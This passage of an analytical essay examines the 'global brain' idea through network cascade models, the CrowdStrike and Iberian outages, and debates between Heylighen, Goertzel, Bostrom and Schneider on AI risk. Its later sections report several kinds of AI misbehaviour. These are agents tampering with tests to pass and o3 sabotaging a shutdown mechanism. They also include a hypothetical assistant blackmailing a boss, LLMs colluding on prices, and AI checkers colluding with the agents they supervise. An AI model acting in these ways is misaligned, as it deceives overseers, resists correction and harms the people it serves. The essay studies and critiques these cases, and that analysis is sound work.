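Below about *p* = 2.46/*k*, the only solution is zero. With *k* = 4, the accident reaches that threshold when it has destroyed about 39% of the nodes.

| Nodes destroyed at the start (*k* = 4) | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
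| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The two interdependent networks do almost as well as a single network until shortly before they collapse. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) says the main difference is that a single network declines continuously, while interdependent ones can collapse abruptly. An engineer who watched the pair survive the loss of 30% of its nodes, and then 38%, might reasonably but wrongly expect it to survive the loss of 40%.

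A collapse can seem to be ending before it becomes total. Suppose 40% of the stations fail. Some of the others are now cut off from the main group, which leaves 53% of the stations working. Only their computers still have power, and some of those are cut off from each other, which leaves 43%. The losses shrink over the next three rounds, which leave 39%, 36% and 34%, and then grow again until nothing works.

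Hubs protect a single network against random failures, but they also lose this advantage when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may rely on a node in the other with hardly any links. Buldyrev and colleagues found that the more unevenly links were distributed among nodes, the more easily random damage destroyed the pair of networks.

More links within a network make it harder to break. If every node had eight links instead of four, the pair would survive until it had lost 69% of its nodes. The fragility comes from one network depending on another. A global brain would increase both the links and the dependence, because it would give people more routes to each other while making power, water, payments and food all rely on the same communications.

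The model is also much harsher than reality. Every node depends on only one partner and has no battery or backup. If each computer had two randomly chosen power stations and needed only one of them, losing 40% of the stations would cut off 16% of the computers in the first round, not 40%. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) studies networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network, and *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017) studies nodes with several suppliers. The basic model also leaves out geography and repairs, and it counts any node outside the main group as failed, although a hospital with its own generator can keep running alone.

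The model understates the risk in one respect, because its nodes fail only when they are cut off, never because they take over the work of a node that failed. So 39% is not an estimate of what real systems could withstand. But the model does show that a system can be close to collapse with very little sign of it.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose software watches computers for signs of an attack. The software works deep inside the operating system, and the company regularly sends it new descriptions of what to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

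The cause was a small mismatch between two programs. According to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024), the program that checked the update expected 21 pieces of information, but the program that used it received only 20. This update was the first to need the twenty-first piece, and Windows crashed when the software looked for it in a part of the memory it should not have read.

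CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction. Somebody often had to go to each one and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online again by 24 July and about 99%, roughly the normal level, by 29 July. These figures, like the explanation in CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), come from the company that caused the problem. According to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), CrowdStrike has since added the missing check and hired two outside firms to review its code.

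Microsoft estimated that the update had hit less than 1% of Windows machines. In the simulations by Albert and colleagues, losing 1% of the nodes at random would have been barely noticeable. But the affected machines were not a random sample. Airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters buy expensive security software, so the affected machines included many that other people relied on. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days because its system for assigning crews couldn't catch up.

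The computers crashed because they all received the same mistake from the same source. They did not bring each other down, so strictly speaking the crashes were not a cascading failure. The cascade came afterwards, when crews and aircraft were in the wrong cities. Nobody could have foreseen the crashes from a wiring diagram, because two unconnected hospitals on different continents can still run the same software.

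The software that failed was meant to protect the network. It is about the closest thing in use to the "global immune system" that Heylighen proposes, and it had to reach every machine quickly to do its job. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. A faulty update sent first to 1% of those 8.5 million machines would crash 85,000 of them. But if a real attack were spreading, the other 99% would be unprotected while the company waited to see how the update performed.

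### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts led by two engineers from Austria and Hungary, whose grids had not been affected. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the blackout the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first ever caused by voltage that was too high.

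Voltage is a kind of electrical pressure, and power stations help hold it down by absorbing what engineers call reactive power. If the voltage gets too high, a power station disconnects to protect its equipment. It then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and the next station disconnects.

This happened in southern and western Spain. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and a second after that 928 across five provinces. The three losses equalled about 6% of the power Spain and Portugal were using. By 12:33:21 the main lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, leaving the peninsula's grid isolated as it collapsed.

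The panel found no single cause. Among the conditions it lists are these:

- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before power stations disconnected.
- Most wind and solar plants ran in a fixed mode that took no account of voltage.
- Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and lost no money by it.
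- Operators had to switch on the devices that absorb spare reactive power by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of that capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

Shortly before the blackout, operators had also dealt with power swinging back and forth across the European grid. They reduced exports to France and connected more lines in southern Spain, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. This damped the swings, but lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. The automatic defences were also suited to a different problem. They cut off customers, which is the right response to a shortage of electricity but could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage.

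Steady voltage is a public good, and a power station that did less than its share to maintain it faced no penalty. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says it had planned the day assuming that every plant would follow the rules, and it recommends a voltage control service that covers all of them. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators, and ENTSO-E's panel deliberately assigned no blame, but both agree that voltage control was inadequate. This is the same free-rider problem as in the games with euros, but in a power grid, which has to work every second.

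The Iberian grid was not very robust, but it was resilient, and the recovery went much better. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers began with the few that don't and built small working islands around them. Spain had eight such islands by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest, although some of the first attempts failed. Hydroelectric plants and the lines from France and Morocco helped to restore the supply (ACER, *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain*, 2025). Portugal's grid was back just after midnight, and by seven the next morning Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of Spanish demand.

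Apart from a small area of France near the border, the rest of Europe was unaffected. The lines that disconnected at 12:33 protected the French and Germans from the collapse, and some of them later carried the power used to restore supply.

### Helbing's case for weaker links

In *Globally networked risks and how to respond* (2013), Dirk Helbing, who studies complex systems at ETH Zurich, argues that disasters like these result from how people have connected things. He thinks that as networks grow bigger and denser, with less held in reserve, they eventually become unstable and can fail even if everyone in charge is skilled and well informed. If he is right, making the global brain more intelligent would not necessarily make it safe.

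Helbing's clearest example is a crowd. When people are packed tightly enough, small pushes pass from body to body and add up until they throw people off their feet, even if nobody panics or behaves badly. By then, telling each person more about the crowd would help little, because they can't move. Earlier information would have helped if it had led the organisers to close the gates, so the example is a better argument against relying on late information than against information in general.

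Links between banks can either absorb a shock or spread it. Suppose two banks each have an independent 10% chance of losing €10 million on their loans, and each can survive a loss of €6 million. On their own, each fails 10% of the time, and both fail 1% of the time. If they swap half their loans and one of the original sets goes bad, each bank loses €5 million and survives. They fail only if both sets go bad, which is still a 1% chance.

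But suppose each bank can survive a loss of only €4 million. Then a single set of bad loans ruins both, and the chance of losing both rises from 1% to 19%. The link is the same in both cases, and only the reserves differ.

Helbing also simulated people playing a prisoner's dilemma on a network. The players moved around looking for the best payoffs and copied whichever neighbour had done best. As he added links, cooperation at first became more common, but beyond a certain density it broke down. Countries can't move, and they can write treaties, so this is only weak evidence that more contact may not keep improving cooperation.

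He doesn't want a central controller, because he thinks large systems are too complicated for one. He gives the example of traffic lights that respond to approaching cars and neighbouring junctions, which he says do better than a control centre with a plan for the whole city. His "guided self-organisation" leaves most decisions to the parts of the system, but somebody still has to set the rules. His view of control is therefore closer to Heylighen's than his warnings suggest.

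### What the remedies cost

Helbing's remedies are mostly familiar to engineers. They include dividing a system into modules that can be isolated, keeping spare capacity and backups, and building in circuit breakers. Each reduces the connection or efficiency that the global brain is supposed to gain.

Separating a network into modules so that failures can't spread also stops the modules from helping each other. Suppose ten regions could each lose a 1,000-megawatt power station at any time. If they are separate, each needs 1,000 megawatts in reserve, or 10,000 in all. If they are connected, a shared reserve of 2,000 megawatts could cover any two failures at once. Separation therefore makes electricity more expensive all the time to protect against failures that would spread on a few days in a generation.

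Dividing up thinking may do much less harm. In the experiments on group problem-solving, partly separated groups sometimes found better solutions than fully connected ones. A global brain might do quite well with research communities that share their findings only occasionally, as long as food and electricity could still move between regions.

Spare capacity always costs money but is only occasionally useful, so a firm that competes on price has a reason to cut it. Suppose a backup system costs a company €1 million a year and prevents an outage that would otherwise happen once every 50 years, costing the company €20 million and its customers another €60 million. The backup would save the company an average of €400,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't buy it, even though the company and its customers together would save €1.6 million a year. Falling friction, which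 Heylighen expects to make society more efficient, would make this worse if it sharpened competition. A regulator could require the backup, but then the safety would come from the regulator rather than from self-organisation.

Helbing points out that the backup also has to be different from the original. A hospital with a second set of computers running the same CrowdStrike software would have lost both sets on the same morning. Paper records would have survived, but staff have to keep practising with paper to be able to rely on it.

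Circuit breakers seem to offer the best trade-off, because they leave a system fully connected until something goes wrong, but they can also make a failure worse. They worked well on the lines between Spain and France. However, the power stations in Spain that disconnected to protect themselves were also acting as circuit breakers, and they caused the collapse. ENTSO-E's panel found that many of their settings broke the rules or didn't suit the needs of the grid. A breaker protects whatever is behind it, and its owner has little reason to consider how it affects everyone else.

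Proponents can rightly answer that a mature global brain could have many modules and spares, as living brains and bodies do. But people would have to build them in on purpose and keep paying for them during the long periods when nothing goes wrong.

### When the network is gone

Some catastrophes would disable the network at the start. The Sun occasionally throws out a huge cloud of charged particles, which can drive strong currents through long power lines if it hits Earth. During the solar storm of 1859, telegraph equipment gave operators electric shocks. A weaker storm in March 1989 brought down Quebec's power grid in about a minute and a half, leaving six million people without power for roughly nine hours.

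The network would at least be useful before the cloud arrived. Satellites would detect it leaving the Sun most of a day earlier, giving grid operators time to reduce the load on their lines and call in staff.

Experts disagree about what a storm like the one in 1859 would do today. A 2008 workshop report by the US National Research Council included an estimate that a severe storm could cost the United States $1–2 trillion in the first year, and that full recovery could take four to ten years. The main fear was that the currents would destroy hundreds of large transformers, which are built to order and may take more than a year to deliver. In 2012 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, judged it more likely that voltage would collapse and the grid would shut down before most of its transformers were damaged. That would be much more like the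 Iberian blackout, with power back in hours or days.

Recovery from a larger blackout would probably be harder than the Iberian recovery, because Spain had neighbours with working grids on two sides and a blackout across a whole continent might leave none. Crews also need to talk to each other while they restart a grid, but phone masts usually have batteries for only a few hours. After that, the dependence that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled would hinder repairs, because crews would need phones to restore the power that the phones run on.

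Recovery also uses resources that only the undamaged parts of the network can supply. Helbing simulated this with 2,500 nodes that could damage their neighbours. Each healthy node produced one unit of resources per round and each repair used 80, so even a completely healthy network could sustain only about 31 repairs a round. It could make more for a while by drawing on its reserves, but once those ran out, the damage spread explosively. The numbers are invented, but a real country also has a limited number of engineers and spare transformers, and it would be wise to use them early, while the damage still looks minor.

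If the power stayed off for months, food would be the hardest problem. Water pumps, fertiliser factories, refrigeration and fuel deliveries all need electricity. People lived without electricity until the late nineteenth century, but there were fewer than two billion of them, and most knew how to farm. The engineer David Denkenberger and his colleagues have studied how to feed everyone after a worldwide loss of industry. They think this is technically possible if people plant more land, work it by hand and with animals, waste less, and eat crops that now go to livestock.

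That plan depends on a lot of cooperation among people who could no longer call or message each other. They would need to know the plan beforehand, since nobody could look it up. Printed instructions, hand pumps and seed stores are cheap compared with a spacecraft or a vaccine factory, but people would have to distribute them while the network was still working.

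## AI systems inside the network: helpers or agents with goals of their own

The breakdowns described so far began with equipment and software that did not work as intended. AI agents raise a different worry, because an agent that works extremely well might still do things its users don't want. Heylighen expects AI systems to make the global brain more capable. Other writers think one such system could dominate the network, or many could combine into something nobody controls.

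### Goertzel's objection

*Return to Eden?* reappeared in a 2015 book that Ben Goertzel edited with his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel. In the book's *Dialogue 11.1*, Ben Goertzel congratulates Heylighen on making a benevolent global brain plausible. But he doesn't think Heylighen has a strong argument that this outcome is likely compared with disasters in which a single AI system becomes superintelligent and dominant before a flourishing global brain emerges.

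The objection is about whether a dominant AI system or a mature global brain comes first. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 4% chance that the AI system appears and a 2% chance that the global brain does, and that whichever arrives first prevents the other. The AI system then arrives first about two times in three. Showing that a global brain would arise if nothing stopped it doesn't change those odds. Heylighen needs a reason to think that a dominant AI system is slow to arrive, or impossible.

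In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) complains that pessimists about AI present terrible outcomes as likely when the formal arguments show only that they are possible. He makes much the same criticism of Heylighen. He believes that pursuing advanced AI will probably do more good than harm, but admits that this is an intuition he cannot prove.

The review also discusses a dilemma from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis. Machines could eventually compute so much more than brains that any combination of the two would have to either limit its machines or become almost entirely machine, with people doing perhaps a quadrillionth of the thinking. Goertzel replies that humans have not made ants obsolete. This is some reassurance that people would survive, but very little that they would have influence, since ants have no say in what humans do. A global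 brain could still include everyone on Earth after their contribution had become negligible.

Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, argues that AI systems are emerging as part of a global brain that people and computers already form. If so, a powerful AI system will develop from this network, and its goals will not be random. But it could still dominate the network, much as a company can dominate the market it grew up in.

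### A mind without a drive

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, published in August, that language models have no goals of their own and so no reason to seize power.

Heylighen begins with living things, which fall apart unless they constantly rebuild themselves. Natural selection has therefore given them a drive to survive, along with inner tests that steer them away from danger. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Because organisms compete for food and mates, many have also evolved a desire to dominate, which he thinks explains why people fight over thrones.

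A language model has no such history. Data centre staff keep it running, and Heylighen says that if the electricity failed it would stop, without trying to restore the supply. Its goals come from its users. Developers and customers select models for usefulness, so he expects the models to be submissive. He worries more that they will flatter people, including people with delusions who need someone to disagree with them.

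This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings ambition. Bostrom, however, argues that a capable system could try to gain resources and influence, and to stay switched on, without any inborn love of power, because these things are useful for almost any task. An agent whose job is to run a data centre has a reason to keep the electricity on, whether or not it cares about itself.

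### Too many possibilities to search

Heylighen has two replies to this. One concerns Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

Heylighen thinks intelligence and values cannot come apart like this, because a system needs values to tell it what is worth thinking about. He takes the example of chess. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns, a game could go in

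30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

different ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. This is the frame problem: a system that tried to consider everything that might matter would never get round to acting.

Language models avoid it by going straight to next steps that seem plausible, which they have learned from human writing. Heylighen thinks they pick up decent values along with knowledge, because people rarely write in favour of murder. He gives zero probability to a model suggesting human flesh as a raw material when asked to design a paperclip factory.

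But the chess example counts against his argument. Computers have beaten the best human players since 1997 without examining every possible game, and their only goal is to win. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play better than any human by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. It needed a way to pick out which moves were worth considering, as Heylighen says, but it developed one by pursuing a single goal and learned no human values.

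Heylighen could answer that chess has fixed rules, and he accepts that more computing power helps greatly with well-structured problems. He would then be claiming that single-minded systems will do badly in the open world. That may be true, but the size of a search doesn't prove it.

Heylighen also argues that no AI system, however intelligent, could eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips. Such a system would have to list hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and so on without end, and then work out how to deal with each one.

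But an agent doesn't have to eliminate every obstacle. A burglar disables the alarm and ignores unlikely dangers. Because an agent can't foresee everything, it has a reason to gather general-purpose resources such as money and power, which help with many different problems. A family with a year's wages in the bank can cope with a burst pipe, an illness or a lost job without having predicted any of them.

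### What reinforcement can teach

The argument about plausibility is Heylighen's best, at least for a chatbot that answers questions. It is weaker for AI agents because, besides training them to imitate human writing, developers give them long tasks, such as repairing a large program, and reinforce whatever led to success. Heylighen himself compares this process to evolution, since successful responses multiply and unsuccessful ones die out.

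An invented example shows what this can do to an implausible idea. Suppose an agent attempts an honest repair 999 times in 1,000, and once in 1,000 it cheats by altering the test that checks its work. Honest repairs pass the test 20% of the time and cheating always passes. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its success, the odds of cheating grow fivefold each round. After *n* rounds they are

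5ⁿ ÷ 999.

The agent cheats about 38% of the time after four rounds and 76% after five. Real training is more gradual and developers try to catch cheating, but rewarding success still pushes agents towards it.

The example also has a limit that favours Heylighen, because training can't reinforce cheating if the agent never tries it. An agent may well never try an idea as strange as the human paperclips, but training can turn rare behaviour, such as tampering with a test, into a habit.

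Developers have already seen this kind of cheating. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model in training had learned to make coding tests pass without solving the problems. That year Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so it could finish a set of maths problems. It occasionally did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

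You wouldn't expect that from a system that would just stop. But a more likely explanation than fear of dying is that training had rewarded o3 for finishing tasks, which it can't do when it is off. Heylighen may therefore be right that language models have no drive to survive, but they can act to stay switched on without one.

He knows that AI systems exploit loopholes in their rewards, and he warns against forcing a model to maximise a single measure. He imagines that only "some misguided company" would do this. But developers routinely reward agents for completing tasks, a much milder practice that still creates some of the same pressure.

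Heylighen relies on guardrails to handle the remaining dangers. One of his examples is an assistant that tries to save its user's job by finding something to blackmail the boss with. Developers can train a model to refuse blackmail, and testers can look for ways around the training. These guardrails work best against harmful actions that somebody has anticipated, and a long task gives an agent more opportunities to find ones that nobody anticipated.

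The paper becomes much less reassuring at the end, where it warns that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection would favour those that spread best, whether or not they were useful. They might then compete with people for electricity. Heylighen therefore advises against letting agents replicate.

It is already hard, though, to distinguish useful models from merely successful ones. Companies run more copies of the models that people use most, but people may use a chatbot heavily because it helps them or because they find it hard to stop. Heylighen himself worries about flattery, for example, which can lead customers to prefer a model that is worse for them.

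### Whether one system could pull ahead

Goertzel's scenario requires one AI system to get far ahead of everything else, most likely by improving itself. Heylighen expects self-improvement to bring diminishing returns because a program working on itself learns little about the world. He made the same point in his earlier case for distributed intelligence.

How far an AI system could improve by redesigning itself depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If the first redesign adds 20% to its original ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the gains (20% + 10% + 5% + …) never total more than 40%. If each redesign instead makes the system 20% better than the previous version, ten redesigns make it about six times as good as the original. Even gains that eventually level off could leave a system far ahead of people.

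Heylighen gives little evidence about the rate. He mentions programs from the 1980s that could examine their own reasoning and led to no spectacular advances, but those programs could not write modern software. He also cites two 2026 case studies by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents did worse than people on open-ended research questions. These studies are more relevant, but there are only two of them, and the agents are improving quickly.

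He also grants that computing power helps greatly with coding. Improving an AI system is largely a matter of writing code and running experiments on computers, so AI research may be one of the fields that AI systems can speed up most. They could also work with others.

The argument for diminishing returns is more persuasive outside computing. In Heylighen's example, a system might find patterns in where burglaries occur, but however intelligent it was, it could not predict who will commit one at a particular moment, because nobody has the data. The same limit would apply to an AI system trying to outmanoeuvre whole societies and to a global brain trying to predict the next pandemic.

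He concludes from this that a collective intelligence is more likely to emerge than a single dominant system. People and AI systems would work together and make up for each other's limitations. But even if no AI system becomes dominant, many powerful systems with different owners could compete for years without forming anything that protects people.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider takes that possibility seriously. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, sets out an argument with four premises:

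1. AI systems keep getting smarter until at least one is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain system, which spans the internet and includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes in this system by exchanging information with it.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

People who are "wired in" therefore become part of a global brain. The journal *Disputatio* published Schneider's paper in January 2026, in an issue dated November 2024.

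She thinks the first premise is already true. Her term "hyperintelligent" covers both superintelligences, which surpass people at everything, and savants, which are far better than people at some things and worse at others. A chatbot that can write ten pages in seconds but invents some of its facts is a savant. This definition sets a low bar, but it is sensible because people who wait for a machine that closely matches human abilities may overlook one that is already extremely powerful in other ways.

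The second premise is the doubtful one. Schneider doesn't claim to know that it is true, but for commercial reasons she expects it to be true within five to ten years unless something unforeseen happens. Alphabet, for example, gains when its search engine, email, maps and documents work together, and an AI system that can handle all of them is the natural way to connect them. The result would be a complex adaptive system, like an economy, whose many parts adjust to each other and produce behaviour that nobody could easily predict from the parts.

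People satisfy the third premise if information goes both ways. A humidity sensor only sends data, but someone who scrolls through social media also receives posts that an algorithm has chosen in response to her earlier behaviour. Schneider discusses brain implants at length, but her argument works even if people only use phones.

The fourth premise is hard to dispute because it is close to a definition, but that also makes the conclusion weaker than it seems. A supermarket's customers are part of its ordering system in the same sense, because their purchases change what the shop stocks and its special offers change what they buy. This connection may influence them a good deal, but it doesn't give the shop a reason to protect them from a pandemic.

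Her global brain also differs from Heylighen's, which includes everyone and has no owner. Hers could belong to a company or a government, and several could exist at once. She calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it and "autonomous" if it sets and pursues its own goals. A leashed-in system may be no safer for the public, because its owner could use it for surveillance or propaganda.

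Schneider calls the older idea of a global brain utopian, and says that proponents such as Heylighen and Goertzel didn't anticipate problems with AI alignment, cybersecurity and social media. That is unfair to some of Heylighen's later work, since *Return to Eden?* warns about ideas that spread through the network and make people lose touch with reality. But Heylighen treats these as faults that a mature global brain will overcome. Schneider points out that a platform may frighten people to keep their attention, because doing so is profitable. In that case the system is working as its owner intended, so there is no fault for a mature global brain to overcome.

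She doesn't think a global brain has to be bad. It could warn people about natural disasters and new diseases, and inform climate research. The same sensors could also let a government watch everyone. She doesn't say which will happen, only that it depends on regulation and relations between countries. Heylighen, by contrast, expects benevolence to emerge from the way the system develops.

### Outcomes that nobody chose

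An AI system kept under control could also escape that control. Schneider's "AI Megasystem Control Problem" arises because each company tries to make its own AI products safe, while the products increasingly interact with those of other companies. Together, the products may behave in ways that no company designed or has the authority to correct. She compares testing each product separately to studying a single bird in order to understand a flock. It may also be unclear which services belong to the combined system, because one app can serve several networks at once.

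Separately owned programs can produce results nobody wants, even when they aren't intelligent. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using automatic pricing for the same book about flies. One program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Each increase triggered the next, until the book cost more than $23 million. Starting from $100, this would take a little over 50 rounds.

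But nobody would say that the two programs wanted an expensive book. Schneider infers new goals from unexpected behaviour rather too quickly. Her main example of AI systems interacting is an OpenAI experiment in which players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek surprised the researchers by using objects around them to gain an advantage. The players found new strategies, but their goals were still the ones the researchers had chosen, hiding and seeking.

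The distinction matters for control. If two rules interact badly, changing one should stop the problem, as a maximum price would have done for the book. A system that pursued a goal would look for a way around the change. Schneider gives good reasons to expect more accidents from interacting rules, and weaker ones to expect systems with goals of their own, although systems made of capable agents could be harder to correct than two pricing rules.

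### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways groups of AI systems can go wrong. Agents that share a goal may fail to work together (miscoordination). Agents with different goals may end up in conflict. Agents may also collude, cooperating in ways that harm someone else.

Miscoordination is the most ordinary of these. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways teams of language models fail at tasks. Some agents ignored what a teammate told them, withheld information another needed, or stopped before the work was finished. Better models and clearer instructions can probably fix much of this, because the agents are all working towards the same result.

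Conflict is harder to fix, because it can arise even if Heylighen is completely right about AI. Suppose every government in early 2021 had had a perfectly obedient agent to buy its vaccines. The agents would have bid against each other for the same limited supply, only faster than human officials did. AI agents that take their goals from people will also take on people's conflicting interests. The language models in public-goods games also show that habits of cooperation can be fragile.

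Some global brain researchers accept that humanity has no common goal to give AI systems. In his review, Goertzel quotes David Weinbaum of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, who compares humanity to an embryo that may never finish developing and says it is far from being a unified entity. Weinbaum thinks people might not agree even on the basic conditions for that development to continue. An AI system that tried to serve everyone would have to choose between conflicting goals, and Heylighen's account of where its goals come from doesn't explain how.

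AI systems can cooperate with each other in ways that harm people. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer let language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Although nobody had told the models to collude, they arrived at prices above the competitive level, at the expense of the firms' customers.

AI systems may not be reliable supervisors of each other. Extra checkers add little if they make the same mistakes, as different language models often do, and they might report nothing if they collude with the agent they are checking. Developers can let agents communicate freely to help them work together, but this also makes collusion easier.

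In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of AI agents had organised themselves during a test. This supports Heylighen's belief that order can arise on a network without a central controller. It also weakens his expectation that such order will serve people, since people had intended the agents to be isolated from each other.

It doesn't show that the agents had acquired a lasting goal of their own. Agents with similar training and similar tasks may cooperate because it helps each of them with the task at hand, and stop when the task is done. We also can't tell from a single test whether agents with different owners and opposed instructions would join forces, which is the case that worries Schneider. Researchers would learn more about shared goals by testing whether such a group kept cooperating when its members' tasks conflicted.

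## Whether one planetary decision-maker would remove the conflict

Proponents reply, with some force, that a true global brain would contain no rival countries, companies or AI agents, just as the liver and kidneys don't compete over which of them supplies the energy to fight an infection. On this view, people still compete because humanity has only partly become an organism, and the competition will fade as it fully becomes one.

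Separate competitors have merged into larger units before, when free-living cells became animals and solitary insects became colonies. It is unclear whether whatever stopped them competing could also work on a planetary scale.

### How cells stopped competing

Nearly every cell in your body descends from the same fertilised egg and carries the same genes. A skin cell's genes can reach the next generation only through the copies in your eggs or sperm, so the cell gains nothing in the long run by outgrowing its neighbours. Some mutant cells multiply anyway. The immune system kills many of them, and the ones it misses can become cancers, which normally die with the patient.

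People are not related in this way. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen compares human society to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can live alone or together. The slime mould is not an encouraging example. When food runs out, the cells of one well-studied species gather into a stalk with spores on top. About a fifth of them die to form the stalk, and biologists have found strains that cheat by leaving other strains to form most of it.

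Heylighen therefore relies on two other mechanisms to explain cooperation among people. The first is conformity. Once a group has a norm against cheating, cheating becomes hard to get away with, and groups with more cooperative norms do better than other groups. In the second, which comes from the evolutionary theorist John Stewart, a "manager", such as a king, takes control of a group to live off part of what it produces. A king who lets his subjects cheat each other has less to tax, so his kingdom loses ground to better-run ones.

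Both mechanisms need several groups. Suppose free riders always leave one more child than cooperators in the same group, but everyone has more children in a group with more cooperators:

| | Cooperators and free riders at first | Children per cooperator | Children per free rider | Cooperators' share before | Cooperators' share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 and 20 | 4 | 5 | 80% | 76% |
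| Group B | 20 and 80 | 1 | 2 | 20% | 11% |
| Both together | 100 and 100 | – | – | 50% | 57% |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises overall, because group A grows much faster. This continues only if people keep forming new groups, some more cooperative than others. If group A were the only group, nothing would offset the fall from 80% to 76%, or the further falls after it.

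### Selection with only one Earth

The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson raised this difficulty with Heylighen in a conversation published as *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021). He thinks a system works well as a whole only if some process has selected it as a whole. Otherwise it may merely be stable, like a primate troop dominated by bullies. He sees superorganisms of a sort in the best-run nations, companies and religions, but very little cooperation on a planetary scale.

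Stewart accepts that selection between groups cannot produce a global superorganism. Ronfeldt quotes him as writing that there can be only one global organisation at a time, so it will not emerge successfully unless people set out to create it. In *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* (2019), Stewart presents creating it as humanity's role in evolution. In an essay for Integral World, he also calls a planet-wide cooperative that includes other species the obvious next step after cells, animals and societies. But if competition drove the earlier steps and will be missing from the next one, they are poor evidence that the next will happen.

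Heylighen answers Wilson that adaptation can spread from neighbour to neighbour. Each agent adjusts until it no longer has trouble with its neighbours, which do the same, and the whole system ends up fairly well adapted. He adds that evolution doesn't require anything to die, just as Belgium doesn't die when it elects a new government. Wilson replies that much business innovation does come from new companies replacing ones that fail.

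Heylighen is right that a system can improve without dying, but neighbours who adjust to each other still have little reason to prepare for a rare disaster. Heylighen also argued that evolution favours flexibility, because a creature that can handle situations A, B, C and D will outlast one that can handle only the first three. Wilson pointed out that this holds only if D keeps happening. Birds on islands without predators often lost the ability to fly, and many died out when sailors brought rats and cats.

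Selection among smaller groups is a more promising reply. Countries and cities constantly copy each other's successes, so a good way to test drinking water can spread around the world without conquest. This should improve the parts that make up a planetary society. But competition between countries rewards what helps one country relative to the others, so it doesn't reward a country for paying to protect everyone, which helps its rivals as much as itself.

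Ronfeldt argues against Stewart that would-be superorganisms are already competing. If so, there is some selection between groups after all, but it favours blocs good at beating other blocs. The competition may also end in nuclear war.

The remaining option is deliberate design. By the end of their conversation, Heylighen and Wilson were close to agreeing that governments should set policies from above and treat them as experiments, while leaving room for self-organisation. Heylighen gave the example of people who refused COVID-19 vaccines. A government could make vaccination compulsory in some workplaces, give privileges to the vaccinated or simply make it easier to get a dose, but it wouldn't know which worked until it tried. Having only one Earth doesn't prevent such experiments, because different countries can try different policies.

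A planetary government would be hard to test. In Stewart's mechanism, a bad manager loses out because better-managed groups overtake the group he manages. A manager of the whole planet would have no such competition, so the designers would need another way to remove a bad one, and that method would have to work the first time.

### A worldwide agreement on values

A planetary decision-maker might have less to do if people wanted the same things. *The Global Superorganism* predicts a worldwide consensus on values, partly because global communication makes people more alike. When two options are about equally good, people tend to choose the one they see more often, which makes it even more common. This is how VHS drove out Betamax, a rival video cassette format.

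Heylighen also thinks people already agree on basic values. All ethical systems condemn murder and theft, and people everywhere value health, friendship, safety and freedom. When he looked at which conditions correlate with happiness across countries, he got a list much like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

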